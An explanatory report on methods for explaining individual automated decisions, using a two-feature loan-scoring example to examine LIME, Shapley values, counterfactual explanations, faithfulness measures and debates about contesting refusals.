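# Explaining individual automated decisions: methods and their reliability

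## Automated decisions about people, and the loan example used throughout

Banks, insurers, employers and courts use computer models to help decide who gets a loan, what a policy costs, whom to interview and whom to release on bail. An explanation of such a decision is an account of why the model produced its output for a particular person. Many of these models are too complicated to understand by inspection, so researchers have developed other methods of explaining their outputs. The reliability of these methods is disputed. The dispute matters most to the decision subject, the person the decision is about, who usually sees only the outcome and any explanation that comes with it.

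Automated decisions are rarely made without any human involvement. In *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey of 118 firms by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, firms reported some automated decision-making in 55% of their uses of AI and fully autonomous decisions in only 2%. Solicitors Journal's *Governing AI across the financial services sector* reports that 16% of the firms used AI to assess credit risk and another 19% planned to. The regulators' 2026 survey covered 196 firms, of which 86% used AI, compared with 75% in 2024. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) points out that the mix of respondents and the scope of the questions had changed, so part of that rise may not be real. Firms remained wary of letting AI make final decisions. Fewer than 10% had given, or expected to give, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their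 own) work such as approving customer outcomes, executing trades or initiating payments, according to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026). Usually, a model produces a number and a person or a fixed rule acts on it.

### Models, scores and cut-offs

A model here is a rule that turns recorded facts about a person into an output. These facts, such as income or the number of late payments, are called features. The output is often a score, and the lender chooses a cut-off, approving applicants who score at or above it and refusing the rest. The decision boundary is the set of feature values at which the decision changes from refusal to approval.

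Most such rules come from data. In the loan example in Zednik's *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019), a learning algorithm correlates the income, age and address of previous applicants with whether they repaid, and the resulting model estimates the risk of lending to somebody new. The developers choose the type of model and the data, but the algorithm sets the numerical values inside the model, so the developers may not know how it reaches a given output. Seeing these values often helps little, because their interactions are very hard to trace. Gradient boosting was the most common type of model in the 2024 survey, at 32% of reported uses. It adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, each of which is a branching series of tests on the features.

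The model is also only one part of the system that makes the decision. Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025), in *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, distinguish the AI model from the AI system around it, which may combine several models with business rules and blacklists. If a lender automatically rejects anyone with a recent bankruptcy, a perfect account of the scoring model will not explain that rejection.

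### The loan example

The lender in this report's loan example uses one model and no further rules. Only two features affect the model's output: income, in thousands of dollars a year, and card utilisation, the percentage of the applicant's credit limit in use.

Score = 600 + 2 × income − card utilisation

The lender approves applicants who score 650 or more. Each extra $1,000 of income adds two points, and each extra percentage point of utilisation subtracts one. The lender's data contain four kinds of applicant in equal numbers.

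| Income ($1,000s) | Card utilisation (%) | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 25 | 655 | Approved |
| 40 | 55 | 625 | Refused |
| 60 | 25 | 695 | Approved |
| 60 | 55 | 665 | Approved |

The average income is 50, the average utilisation 40 and the average score 660. Because the four kinds are equally common, income and utilisation are unrelated in this population, so knowing what someone earns doesn't help predict how much of their credit limit they use.

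The file also has a column for neighbourhood income, which is not used to calculate the score. It tracks personal income exactly, so anyone who knows one of the two figures for an applicant can work out the other. A method that uses only the records and their scores therefore cannot determine which of the two columns affects the score.

The applicant who wants an explanation has an income of 40 and a utilisation of 55. The score is 600 + 80 − 55 = 625, and the lender refuses the loan because this is 25 points below the cut-off. It is also 35 points below the average. Some methods explain the 35-point difference from the average applicant, while others look for changes that would raise the score by the 25 points needed to reach the cut-off.

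The decision boundary is the line where twice the income minus the utilisation equals 50. An applicant with income 50 and utilisation 50 is on this line, and so is one with income 45 and utilisation 40. The applicant with income 40 and utilisation 55 is on the refusal side.

Real credit models have far more features than this one, and the features interact. But the small model's workings are fully known, so anyone can check an explanation of the 625 by arithmetic. If a method gives a misleading answer here, the model's complexity is not the cause. A method that works on a straight-line formula may still fail on a model made of a thousand decision trees, so evidence that it works on larger models has to come from experiments on them.

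### One decision or the whole model

Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models*, distinguish global interpretability, where a person can follow the entire logic of a model, from local interpretability, where they can understand only the reasons for a specific decision. The formula above describes the loan model globally. An explanation of why this applicant scored 625 is local and may not hold for anyone else. For example, at a utilisation of 55, the lender refuses people earning $40,000 but approves people earning $60,000. A decision subject mostly wants the local explanation, but an auditor who suspects that the lender treats a whole group badly will need more than that.

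A post hoc explanation comes from a separate method applied after the model has been trained. Martens and colleagues observe that this leaves two systems instead of one, the model and the algorithm that explains it, and that the second can itself be complicated. Some post hoc methods work on any type of model, and *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021) calls these model-agnostic. Model-specific methods work on only one type.

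An inherently interpretable model needs no second system to explain it, because a reader can follow how the model itself reached each output. Guidotti and colleagues list decision trees, rules and linear models as the types that researchers generally accept as readable. Larger models are harder to understand, and researchers often use the depth of a tree or the number of rules as a rough measure of this difficulty. The loan score is a linear model with only two terms, so it is easy to interpret. One can still run a post hoc method on it as though the formula were hidden, and then compare the resulting explanation with the formula.

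Some writers treat "explainable" and "interpretable" as synonyms and others distinguish between them, an inconsistency that Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) complain about in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*.

### Who wants an explanation

Whether a model is opaque depends on who is trying to understand it. Zednik takes this point from the philosopher Paul Humphreys, who calls a system opaque to a person at a particular time if that person does not know all the elements that matter for understanding it. The loan formula is fully transparent to the lender's analysts, but to an applicant holding a refusal letter it is as opaque as any neural network. Simplifying the model does not help the applicant until somebody shows it to them.

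*Interpretable to Whom?* (Tomsett, Braines and colleagues, 2018) describes what each party to a loan application wants. The decision subject wants to know why the lender refused, either to challenge the decision or to learn how to get a better score next time. The decision-makers, here the lender's staff, want to be sure they decide well. These aims can conflict, because a lender may fear that applicants who understand the score too well will game it. Past applicants also have a stake because the model learned from their records, though they may not know this.

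Auditors and regulators look beyond the individual case and examine the model itself. *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues, 2019) reports from interviews with people in technology and finance that financial organisations audited every model internally before using it, and hoped explanations would help test its soundness. One such test changes an input slightly and checks for an unexpectedly large jump in the output. Regulators check whether the lender complies with the law, including discrimination law, and the list of features may not be enough to settle that. Guidotti and colleagues describe a program that St George's Hospital Medical School in London used to screen applicants in the 1970s and 1980s. It had no field for ethnicity, but it inferred ethnicity and sex from surnames and places of birth, and made women and ethnic minorities less likely to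 get an interview.

The same survey cites a study of 500,000 credit records in which 29% of consumers had scores that differed by at least fifty points between the three big US credit bureaus, Experian, TransUnion and Equifax. At least some of those scores must have been poor measures of credit risk. A gap of that size can cost a borrower tens of thousands of dollars over the life of a mortgage, which gives applicants a simpler reason to ask questions.

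Bhatt and colleagues spoke to roughly fifty people at about thirty organisations. In the organisations that used explanation methods, the most common users were engineers looking for faults in the models they had built, followed by domain experts such as loan officers. Explanations seldom reached the people affected by the decisions. The sample was small, and many of the organisations belonged to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit group concerned with responsible practice, so if anything they were probably more forthcoming with explanations than most.

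Explanation methods have since become routine in finance. In the 2024 Bank of England survey, 81% of the firms using AI used at least one, most often feature importance rankings (72%) or Shapley values (64%). These figures count firms that use a method anywhere in their business, so they don't measure how many customers saw the results.

### How the field grew

Work on explanations is older than the field's current name. MYCIN, a medical advice program of the 1970s, had a substantial explanation component, and by the 1990s researchers were trying to make sense of neural networks. Afroogh and colleagues credit two events of 2016 with turning this scattered interest into a field. The US defence research agency DARPA set up a programme on "explainable AI", from which the abbreviation XAI comes, and the European Union adopted the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The regulation entitles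 people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions, though legal scholars disagree about how much of a right to explanation this amounts to. The number of conference papers in the review *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022) rises steadily from 2016, with a marked jump in 2018. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) counts 934 publications on "explainable artificial intelligence" in the Web of Science database for 2022 and 1,963 for 2024. Doubts have grown too, and Afroogh and colleagues now want researchers to stop offering end users post hoc explanations of complex models and to have experts verify the outputs instead. Their argument is mainly about deep neural networks and language models, and it does not automatically apply to a credit model with twenty columns of data.

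### The public datasets

Experiments on explanations of decisions about people return again and again to a few public datasets.

- FICO HELOC holds anonymised applications for home-equity lines of credit (loans secured on a house), with a record of whether each borrower repaid, and comes from the US scoring company FICO.
- German Credit describes 1,000 borrowers in Germany and labels each as a good or a bad credit risk.
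- Adult consists of records from the 1994 US census, from which a model has to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year.
- COMPAS contains the scores that a commercial tool gave to criminal defendants in Florida for their risk of reoffending, together with what they later did, and became well known when journalists at ProPublica reported in 2016 that the tool wrongly rated black defendants as high risk about twice as often as white ones.

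No lender or court has ever used the labels in the Adult dataset to make a decision, so results on that dataset show how a method behaves, not what happened to people subject to real decisions.

### The kinds of explanation

For the applicant with a score of 625, an explanation could take any of these forms:

- A feature attribution is a list of numbers, one per feature, for how much each contributed to the output. LIME obtains the numbers by fitting a simple model to the complex model's outputs near one case. Shapley values average a feature's contribution over all the orders in which features could be revealed, and SHAP is the family of methods and software that computes them.
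- A counterfactual explanation states changed feature values under which the model would have decided differently.
- Advice on algorithmic recourse concerns the applicant's ability to obtain approval through actions open to them.
- An explanation by similar cases points to past applicants who resemble this one, or to the training records that most influenced the output.
- An inherently interpretable model allows the lender to show the applicant the calculation itself.
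- An adverse action notice is the document that a US creditor must send when it refuses credit or worsens its terms, with the principal reasons or the right to obtain them.

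## What counts as an explanation of a decision

When the applicant in the loan example asks why the lender refused, the lender could reply with the arithmetic behind the score of 625, which gives the causes of the model's output. But people also use "explanation" to mean a justification of the decision, advice on changing the outcome, or evidence for contesting the decision.

Martens and colleagues distinguish "Why did the system deny me credit?" from "Why am I not credit-worthy?" The second question is about the applicant's chances of repaying. The system's arithmetic explains the denial but may not explain those chances, because a model can predict repayment well from features that do not cause it.

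Writers use "justification" in two senses. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, use it to mean the case for using a model at all, which experts make by testing the model's reliability and fairness across everyone it will score. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, uses it to mean reasons for an individual decision that are valid under the law and the contract. The arithmetic behind a score provides neither kind of justification, since a lender could correctly compute a score of 625 from a formula that has nothing to do with repayment.

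An applicant who wants advice accepts the lender's refusal and hopes to succeed next time, whereas one who contests the refusal suspects it was wrong and hopes to change it.

Suppose the lender's file wrongly says that the applicant uses 55% of their credit limit, when they really use 25%. With the right figure, the score would be 655 and the lender would approve the application. The lender doesn't know about the mistake and tells the applicant that an income of $52,500 would have been enough. That is true of the model, because 600 + 105 − 55 = 650. But it is poor advice unless the applicant can find another $12,500 a year, and it doesn't justify the refusal, because it gives no reason to think that people who earn less won't repay. It is also useless for contesting the decision, because the error is in the utilisation figure, not the income. If the lender had instead said that a utilisation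 of 30% would have been enough, the applicant would have spotted the mistake at once. Huang and Grote describe a mortgage applicant in the same position, whose recorded debt-to-income ratio is wrong. A counterfactual explanation will expose the error only if it involves the faulty figure.

### Refused rather than approved

In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence: Insights from the Social Sciences* (2019), Tim Miller drew on philosophy and psychology to argue that people ask for explanations contrastively. They want to know why one thing happened rather than another they had in mind. Miller calls what happened the fact and the alternative the foil. For a refused applicant, the natural foil is approval. A good answer cites the differences between the fact and the foil and can leave out the many causes they share.

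Using "approved" as the foil still leaves a choice of which approved applicant to compare with. One in the loan example has the same income as our applicant but a utilisation of 25%, and scores 655, so utilisation accounts for the whole 30-point difference. Another has the same utilisation but an income of $60,000, and scores 665, so income accounts for the whole 40-point difference. Both comparisons are correct, so a lender that is free to choose the foil can largely choose the explanation. For credit notices, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, favour a comparison close to the approval standard, because that is the standard the applicant failed to meet.

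### Vredenburgh's right to explanation

Kate Vredenburgh's *The Right to Explanation* (2022) derives this right from what she calls informed self-advocacy. People need to understand the rules that institutions apply to them so that they can plan around those rules and object when an institution treats them wrongly. One of her cases is Kyle Behm, a job applicant with bipolar disorder. Using an algorithm that took account of personality tests, employers turned him down for low-skill service jobs. Behm had reports from earlier jobs indicating that his condition did not affect his work, but they could help him only if he knew that the tests mattered.

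Huang and Grote review several objections to Vredenburgh's argument. Some critics complain of a double standard, because few institutions run by humans offer this much transparency. Others doubt that laypeople have the statistical and specialist knowledge to use the information they receive, an objection Grote had made in an earlier paper with Paulo. Vredenburgh suggests that expert case workers could help, which answers this objection but adds to the expense. Some critics would rather have independent bodies certify that models are safe. This would avoid the expense of case workers, but Huang and Grote reply that it leaves the individual with no part to play. Vredenburgh's argument seems strongest as a case for information that people can use to plan or object, and it gives no special support to a list of feature attributions.

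### Faithfulness and plausibility

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation represents what the model does in a given case. Plausibility is how convincing people find the explanation. If the lender blamed the refusal on unstable employment, many applicants would believe it, but the explanation would be unfaithful because the loan model has no such feature. A faithful explanation can also be implausible. An applicant would find it absurd that asking for a larger loan improves the chance of approval, but if a model behaves that way, the explanation is faithful and its absurdity suggests a fault in the model. Asking people whether an explanation makes sense therefore doesn't test its faithfulness.

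Martens and colleagues, in the 2026 version of their warning about explanations, define a good explanation as one that fits the recipient's mental model, the person's picture of how something works. By this definition alone, an explanation could count as good just for being plausible. They recognize this danger and describe a doctor who follows bad advice because the explanation matches the doctor's views, even though the AI model does not.

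An explanation can be unfaithful to the model, irrelevant, unstable, incoherent, revealing, unnecessary or cherry-picked. An approximate SHAP explanation can be unstable, picking out different features when an analyst runs it twice with different random seeds. A list of 100 features is unnecessary if another $200 of income would have changed the decision. A bank would be cherry-picking if it advised a woman to earn more, stay ten years longer in her job and borrow $100,000 less, but hid the fact that it would have approved her as a man. All of that advice could be true of the model, so a faithful explanation can still be cherry-picked.

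Martens and colleagues link these faults to seven kinds of harm, including wrong decisions, breaches of privacy and manipulation. Most of the examples are invented, and they call for studies of how common and how serious each fault is.

### Three measures that disagree

Researchers have proposed many ways to quantify faithfulness. Shanklin and colleagues compare three of them in detail. In the formulas below, x is the case and s(x) is how strongly the model supports the output being explained. If that output is a refusal, a higher s(x) means a clearer refusal.

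Infidelity = E[(φ · I − (s(x) − s(x − I)))²]

Yeh and colleagues proposed this measure, called infidelity, in 2019. φ is the list of attributions and I is a random change to the features. Multiplying each attribution by the change in its feature and adding up the results gives φ · I, the change in s predicted from the attributions. Infidelity is the average squared difference between the predicted and actual changes in s, so lower is better.

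Sufficiency = s(x) − s(x with only R kept)

Comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x with R removed)

In 2020, DeYoung and colleagues proposed two measures, sufficiency and comprehensiveness, for explanations of models that classify text. Both measure how far the model's score for its original output falls when part of the input is removed. Sufficiency is the fall when only the features that the explanation picks out as important are kept. A low value is better, because it suggests that those features are enough to produce the output. Comprehensiveness is the fall when those features are removed, and a high value is better because it suggests that the output depends on them.

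For the loan applicant, suppose s is the number of points below the cut-off, here 25, and any removed feature takes its average value. An explanation that names only income then has a sufficiency of 15 and a comprehensiveness of 20. One that names only utilisation has a sufficiency of 20 and a comprehensiveness of 15. Income does better on both measures, since lower sufficiency and higher comprehensiveness are better. Because the loan score is a simple sum, the two measures always add up to 35, the applicant's distance from the average score, so an explanation that does better on one must do better on the other.

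When features interact, that guarantee no longer holds. Shanklin and colleagues construct a model with four yes-or-no features and a case where all four are present and s is 20. Removing the features one at a time lowers s by 12, 3, 2 and 1. They then compare three explanations, taking the two features with the highest attributions as R.

| Explanation | Attributions | R | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
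|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12, 3, 2, 1 | Features 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| B | 2, 4, 3, 1 | Features 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| C | 2, 1, 4, 3 | Features 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

A matches the four individual drops exactly, so its infidelity is zero. But features 1 and 2 alone produce an s of only 1, which gives A the worst sufficiency score. B scores better than C on sufficiency but worse on comprehensiveness. Any two of the three measures rank at least one pair of explanations in opposite orders.

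This existence proof uses an artificial model, so it doesn't show how often real credit models produce such reversals. Shanklin and colleagues consider the faithfulness requirement incomplete, not meaningless, because it calls for accuracy without specifying what someone who gives an explanation is claiming. A lender who names two features may mean that the refusal depended on them, or that they were enough to cause it. Once the lender specifies which, the question of faithfulness has a definite answer. A claim that an explanation method is "faithful" should therefore carry little weight until the method's developers say which measure they used and why it suits the purpose.

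### Whether an explanation can show that the decision was wrong

An explanation can be faithful on every measure and still leave the applicant unable to tell whether the lender made a mistake. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) argue in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* that this is generally the case. They distinguish two ways a refusal can be wrong. It is normatively incorrect if the applicant would have repaid. Nobody can observe that in advance, so lenders estimate the probability of repayment and accept some risk of error. A refusal is epistemically incorrect if the applicant's true features put that probability above the lender's threshold, but the lender refuses because its model or data are inaccurate.

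Their argument runs as follows:

1. To overturn a refusal on the lender's own principles, an applicant must show that this particular refusal was incorrect in one of these senses.
2. Counterfactuals, LIME and anchors (sets of conditions that make the same decision very likely for similar cases) describe how the model's output varies around the applicant. They contain no information about who actually repays.
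3. To detect an error, the applicant must therefore add a belief about how lending should work, for example that near-identical people should get the same decision, that a higher income should never hurt, or that certain facts are enough for approval.
4. Even if the belief is correct, a clash between it and the explanation shows only that the model is wrong somewhere in the neighbourhood of the applicant's case.
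5. Most models are wrong somewhere in the neighbourhood.
6. So the explanation does not give sufficient grounds for overturning the refusal.

The argument depends mostly on the fourth step. For example, two people who each earn $40,000 and have utilisations of 30% and 31% score 650 and 649, so the lender approves the first and refuses the second. If people this similar should get the same decision, the lender has made a mistake, but the mistake may have been to approve the first. Freiesleben and colleagues prove a version of this step for each of the three methods. The result for LIME is the weakest, because an attribution in the wrong direction shows only that some estimated probability nearby is wrong, perhaps by too little to change any decision. They expect other explanation methods to do no better, but have not proved it.

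### What applicants could receive instead

Freiesleben and colleagues propose showing applicants the feature values the lender used and letting them try a limited number of alternative values in the model. In the example with the faulty file, the applicant would see the 55, enter 25 and get 655. The lender could dispute the 25, but it could hardly dispute the 655 without casting doubt on its own model.

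They would also disclose model multiplicity, here meaning how many equally well-founded models would have decided the other way. If 30 out of 100 such models approve the applicant and 70 refuse, at least 30 are wrong, whichever decision is right. This minimum can't exceed half the models, so it can make a refusal look arbitrary but can't establish that it was a mistake.

Lastly, applicants could add facts that the model has no input for. A student flagged by cheating-detection software can produce handwritten notes and earlier drafts, and a loan applicant might produce a new employment contract. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that if a lender predicts as well as its information allows, more information cannot increase the expected number of wrong decisions, though it can still make an individual decision worse. Lenders rarely have a model that includes the new fact, so the applicant has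 to argue that it matters, and the two sides end up negotiating.

Supporting contestation is expensive for the lender, which has to train many models and read what people send in, and it may expose trade secrets. Freiesleben and colleagues respond that if a lender can't support contestation, it may be questionable whether it should automate the decision at all. In their reading, the GDPR arguably already grants access to the evidence needed for contestation. In case C-203/22 (February 2025), the EU Court of Justice held that people can demand an intelligible account of how a company actually used their data to reach an automated result, and that a complex formula alone is not enough.

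### What counterfactuals can still do

Huang and Grote require less of an explanation. They count a decision as contestable if the person has enough evidence to trigger a review, even if that evidence isn't strong enough to overturn the decision. An error the model makes on a similar case might occasionally be enough to trigger a review, but it is weak evidence if nearly every model makes such errors.

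Cases of discrimination provide a better reply to the argument. In one of Huang and Grote's examples, an employer's model rejects Kenji but would have accepted him if he had been white and otherwise the same. Kenji doesn't need to know who would have done the job well, because the model's dependence on race is itself the fault. Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately leave ethical objections like this aside, so their argument does not address it. Another year of experience might be the smallest change that would have got Kenji the job, but Huang and Grote think he should still be free to rely on the counterfactual about race.

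A rejected candidate may struggle to obtain an explanation that reveals discrimination, because the employer has every reason to disclose one about experience instead. Combinations of characteristics matter too. A model might still reject a candidate if only their race were changed to white or only their sex to male, but accept them if both were changed. With ten yes-or-no characteristics, there are 1,023 combinations to check. An explanation designed as advice will seldom include the characteristics that count as evidence of discrimination, because people cannot change most of them.

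Counterfactuals help less when the model is reasonable in general but wrong about one person. Huang and Grote imagine Yaojun, a vegan for whom a hospital's model predicts chronic fatigue. The model has learned that vegans often lack iron, but Yaojun has thalassaemia and tends to have too much. A counterfactual about his diet would show him which pattern to challenge only if he already knew the relevant medicine, and his challenge would rest mainly on his diagnosis, which comes from outside the model.

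Huang and Grote therefore propose that people choose their own queries with a case worker's help. The number of queries has to be limited because repeated queries can leak private data or let someone copy the model. To find errors in a person's record, they recommend simply asking that person to check it. So the two accounts lead to much the same practical measures, although they differ on how much an explanation must prove.

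### Justification instead of explanation

Górski thinks technical explanations are the wrong kind for lenders to give applicants. He borrows a distinction from the philosophy of science between the context of discovery, which is how someone arrives at a conclusion, and the context of justification, which is how they defend it. The parties to a court case expect the judge to give the facts, the relevant law and an argument that connects them, not a record of the judge's brain activity. A Polish court that relies on an expert cannot simply report that the expert has decided, and Górski thinks a bank that relies on a credit score should not be able to simply cite the score. He wants the bank to state the facts and the legal and contractual provisions behind the refusal, along with which kinds of data it used and why they were relevant.

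Górski cites studies in which lawyers did not know how to interpret the output of LIME, SHAP and similar methods. These studies are only indirect evidence about credit decisions, because they dealt with legal work, where the explanations included passages of text with the influential words marked. A refused borrower reading two numbers about income and card utilisation has an easier task.

The danger is that a lender may write a respectable justification for a decision that the model based on other factors. Górski reads the right to explanation under EU law as covering both justifications and technical explanations, which reduces this danger but doesn't remove it. His comparison with judges is also weakest here. A higher court can apply a judge's stated reasons afresh and reverse the ruling if they fail, but a credit model keeps scoring people the same way whatever reasons the lender writes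 down. Somebody still has to check those reasons against the model.

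## Feature attribution: LIME, Shapley values and the treatment of missing features

One way to check a lender's stated reasons against its model is to calculate how much each feature contributed to the output. LIME and Shapley values are the best-known methods. Both run the model on altered versions of the applicant's record and measure how the output changes, so they work on any type of model. But they alter the record differently and compare the applicant with different people, and these choices can change which feature appears to be the main reason for a refusal.

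### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. A complex model may be impossible to summarise as a whole, but a simple linear formula may still approximate it well around a single case. LIME looks for that formula in five steps:

1. Make many altered copies of the case.
2. Run the model on each copy and record the output.
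3. Give each copy a weight that is larger the closer it is to the original case.
4. Select a small number of features, K, using the lasso, a form of regression that shrinks the weights of less useful features to zero.
5. Fit a weighted linear regression to the outputs using only those K features, and report its weights as the explanation.

In symbols, LIME chooses the simple model g that minimises

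Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g), with π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

Here f is the complex model, x is the case and z is an altered copy. D measures the distance between x and z, and σ sets the width of the neighbourhood by controlling how quickly the weight π falls with distance. Ω is a complexity penalty, which in this version is infinite if g uses more than K features and zero otherwise.

Ribeiro and colleagues mostly explain models of text and images, where an altered copy lacks some of the words or has patches greyed out. With a loan record, an analyst can vary the figures instead. If income, utilisation and neighbourhood income vary independently across the copies, the regression recovers the loan score exactly, because the score is itself a linear formula. The weights are +2 for each $1,000 of income, −1 for each point of utilisation and 0 for neighbourhood income. These weights are slopes,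 so they show how a change in each feature would change the score, not how many points the feature has taken off this applicant's score.

LIME can also explain a yes/no output, but in the loan example the result can mislead. If the copies vary income by at most 5 and utilisation by at most 10 in either direction, the best copy has an income of 45 and a utilisation of 45 and scores only 645, so the lender refuses every copy. The regression then has no variation to explain and returns zero for every feature. No change this small would alter the decision, but an applicant who saw the zeros might conclude that income and utilisation had nothing to do with the refusal.

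A wider neighbourhood changes the fitted weights. For example, four copies, all equally far from the applicant, could combine an income of 25 or 55 with a utilisation of 35 or 75. The lender approves only the copy with income 55 and utilisation 35. The fitted weights are then about +1.7 percentage points of approval per $1,000 of income and −1.25 per point of utilisation. Their ratio is 4 to 3, compared with 2 to 1 in the lender's formula. This dependence on the neighbourhood is one source of the instability that the next section examines.

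Ribeiro and colleagues accept that there may be no faithful linear explanation if the model is highly non-linear even near the case, and they suggest measuring how well the explanation fits the altered copies. That check would not have flagged the zeros, because a constant fits a set of identical refusals perfectly.

LIME has a better record in finding faults. Ribeiro and colleagues used it to explain a classifier that sorted messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy, and found that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting", which appeared in 22% of the training messages, nearly all of them about atheism. An engineer can spot a fault like this as long as the suspicious word ranks near the top of LIME's list, even if its weight is inaccurate, but an applicant who wants to know how much income mattered needs accurate weights.

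### Shapley values

In 1953 the game theorist Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide winnings among players who have cooperated. To explain a model, researchers treat the features as the players and the output as the winnings. In the loan example, the amount to divide is the 35-point difference between the applicant's score and the average. Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019) point out in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* that Shapley values start from the average over everyone, whereas LIME's reference point is an average over similar cases.

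The calculation reveals the applicant's features one at a time. Whenever the expected score changes, the feature just revealed gets the credit or blame. Because a feature's contribution can depend on what came before it, the Shapley value is the average over all possible orders:

φ(j) = Σ [ |S|! × (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S with j) − v(S) ]

M is the number of features, and the sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out feature j. v(S) is the expected score when only the features in S are known. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the features in S come before j.

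In the loan formula, the order of income and utilisation makes no difference. To illustrate the averaging, suppose the lender deducts a further 10 points when income is 40 and utilisation is 55. The applicant's score then falls to 615 and the average to 657.5.

| Order | Change due to income | Change due to utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| Income first | 657.5 to 635 (−22.5) | 635 to 615 (−20) |
| Utilisation first | 640 to 615 (−25) | 657.5 to 640 (−17.5) |
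| Average of both orders | −23.75 | −18.75 |

Without the deduction, the values are −20 and −15. The deduction puts the applicant another 7.5 points below the average. Each feature gets half of that because neither triggers the deduction alone.

Shapley values are popular partly because they are the only values that satisfy four axioms:

- Efficiency: the values add up to the difference between the output and the average.
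- Symmetry: two features that add the same amount to every set of other features have the same value.
- Dummy: a feature that adds nothing to any set has a value of zero.
- Linearity: if two models' outputs are added together, each feature's values are added together too.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, the paper that introduced SHAP, prove a similar result from a different list of properties. One of them, consistency, requires that a feature's attributed value not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much to every set of other features as before. LIME's usual settings don't guarantee these properties.

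Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, point out that Shapley values are the only way to divide the credit if all of the axioms are required, but that dropping any one of symmetry, dummy or linearity allows others. Someone who sees no reason to require linearity when explaining a refused loan therefore has no proof that Shapley values are the right choice. The axioms also don't specify how to calculate v, the expected score for each set of known features, and most of the dispute about Shapley values is about that calculation.

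### KernelSHAP and TreeSHAP

The number of sets doubles with every extra feature, so a model with 20 features has more than a million of them. Lundberg and Lee's KernelSHAP avoids going through them all. It fits a linear regression to the expected scores of a sample of sets, with an on/off switch for each feature, and gives each set the weight

(M − 1) / [ (number of sets of size |S|) × |S| × (M − |S|) ]

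The weight is infinite for the empty set and the full set, which forces the regression to match the average score for the empty set and the applicant's actual score for the full set. With 20 features, a set of one feature has a weight of 0.05 and a set of ten has a weight of about one millionth. Since most sets hardly affect the answer, a sample that favours sets with larger weights can be accurate.

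The loan with the extra deduction shows why a regression gives Shapley values. Revealing income alone changes the expected score by −22.5, and revealing utilisation alone changes it by −17.5. These changes add up to −40, but the values have to add up to −42.5. The two single-feature sets have equal weights, so the least-squares solution divides the missing −2.5 equally between the two features, giving −23.75 and −18.75 as before.

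*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) derives KernelSHAP as one case of a general method that fits a simple model to a complex model's outputs on altered copies of the input. LIME uses the same method but weights the copies by a rule of thumb, favouring those close to the original. KernelSHAP gives copies that keep only one feature as much weight as copies that lose only one.

TreeSHAP works only on models made of decision trees, whose structure lets it calculate Shapley values quickly. It is important in lending because gradient-boosted trees are common there. According to Kumar and colleagues, the name covers two methods that fill in missing features differently. One estimates the expected score from the training cases that ended up in each leaf of the tree. A lender that reports only that it used "TreeSHAP" therefore hasn't specified which method it used. Aas and colleagues found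 in simulations that TreeSHAP could be very inaccurate when features were related to each other.

### Two ways of filling in a missing feature

The model needs a figure for every feature, even when the calculation treats some of them as unknown. An interventional Shapley value fills in the missing features from the whole population, without regard to the features already known. A conditional Shapley value fills them in only from people who share the known features. If x is the applicant's record and X is a random record from the data, the two versions of v are:

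Interventional: v(S) = E[ f(features in S from x, the rest from X) ]

Conditional: v(S) = E[ f(X), given that X matches x on the features in S ]

In the loan example, neighbourhood income now counts as a third feature. The formula does not use it, but it tracks personal income exactly.

| Features known | Expected score, interventional | Expected score, conditional |
|---|---|---|
| None | 660 | 660 |
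| Income | 640 | 640 |
| Utilisation | 645 | 645 |
| Neighbourhood | 660 | 640 |
| Income and utilisation | 625 | 625 |
| Income and neighbourhood | 640 | 640 |
| Utilisation and neighbourhood | 645 | 625 |
| All three | 625 | 625 |

The columns differ only in the two rows where the neighbourhood is known and the income is not. In the conditional version, anyone who knows that the applicant lives in the poorer neighbourhood also knows that their income is 40. Averaging over the six possible orders gives these values:

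| | Income | Utilisation | Neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional | −20 | −15 | 0 |
| Conditional | −10 | −15 | −10 |

Both rows add up to −35 and satisfy the axioms. But the main reason for the low score is income in the first row and utilisation in the second, although the applicant, the formula and the data are the same.

### The case for interventional values

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, defend the interventional version of v with a causal argument. An attribution is supposed to show how each input affected the model's output. Inside the computer, the inputs cause the output, regardless of what causes what in the applicant's life. To measure the effect of a cause, one sets it to a value and leaves everything else alone. Typing 40 into the income field does not change the neighbourhood field, so the other inputs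 should keep their usual distribution, as they do in the interventional version.

Their main evidence against the conditional version is a model with two yes-or-no features that always match. The model returns the value of one feature and ignores the other, yet both get the same conditional value, either +0.25 or −0.25. The ignored feature's nonzero value doesn't break the dummy axiom, which requires a zero only for features that never change v. In the conditional version, an ignored feature changes v if it carries information about a feature the model uses.

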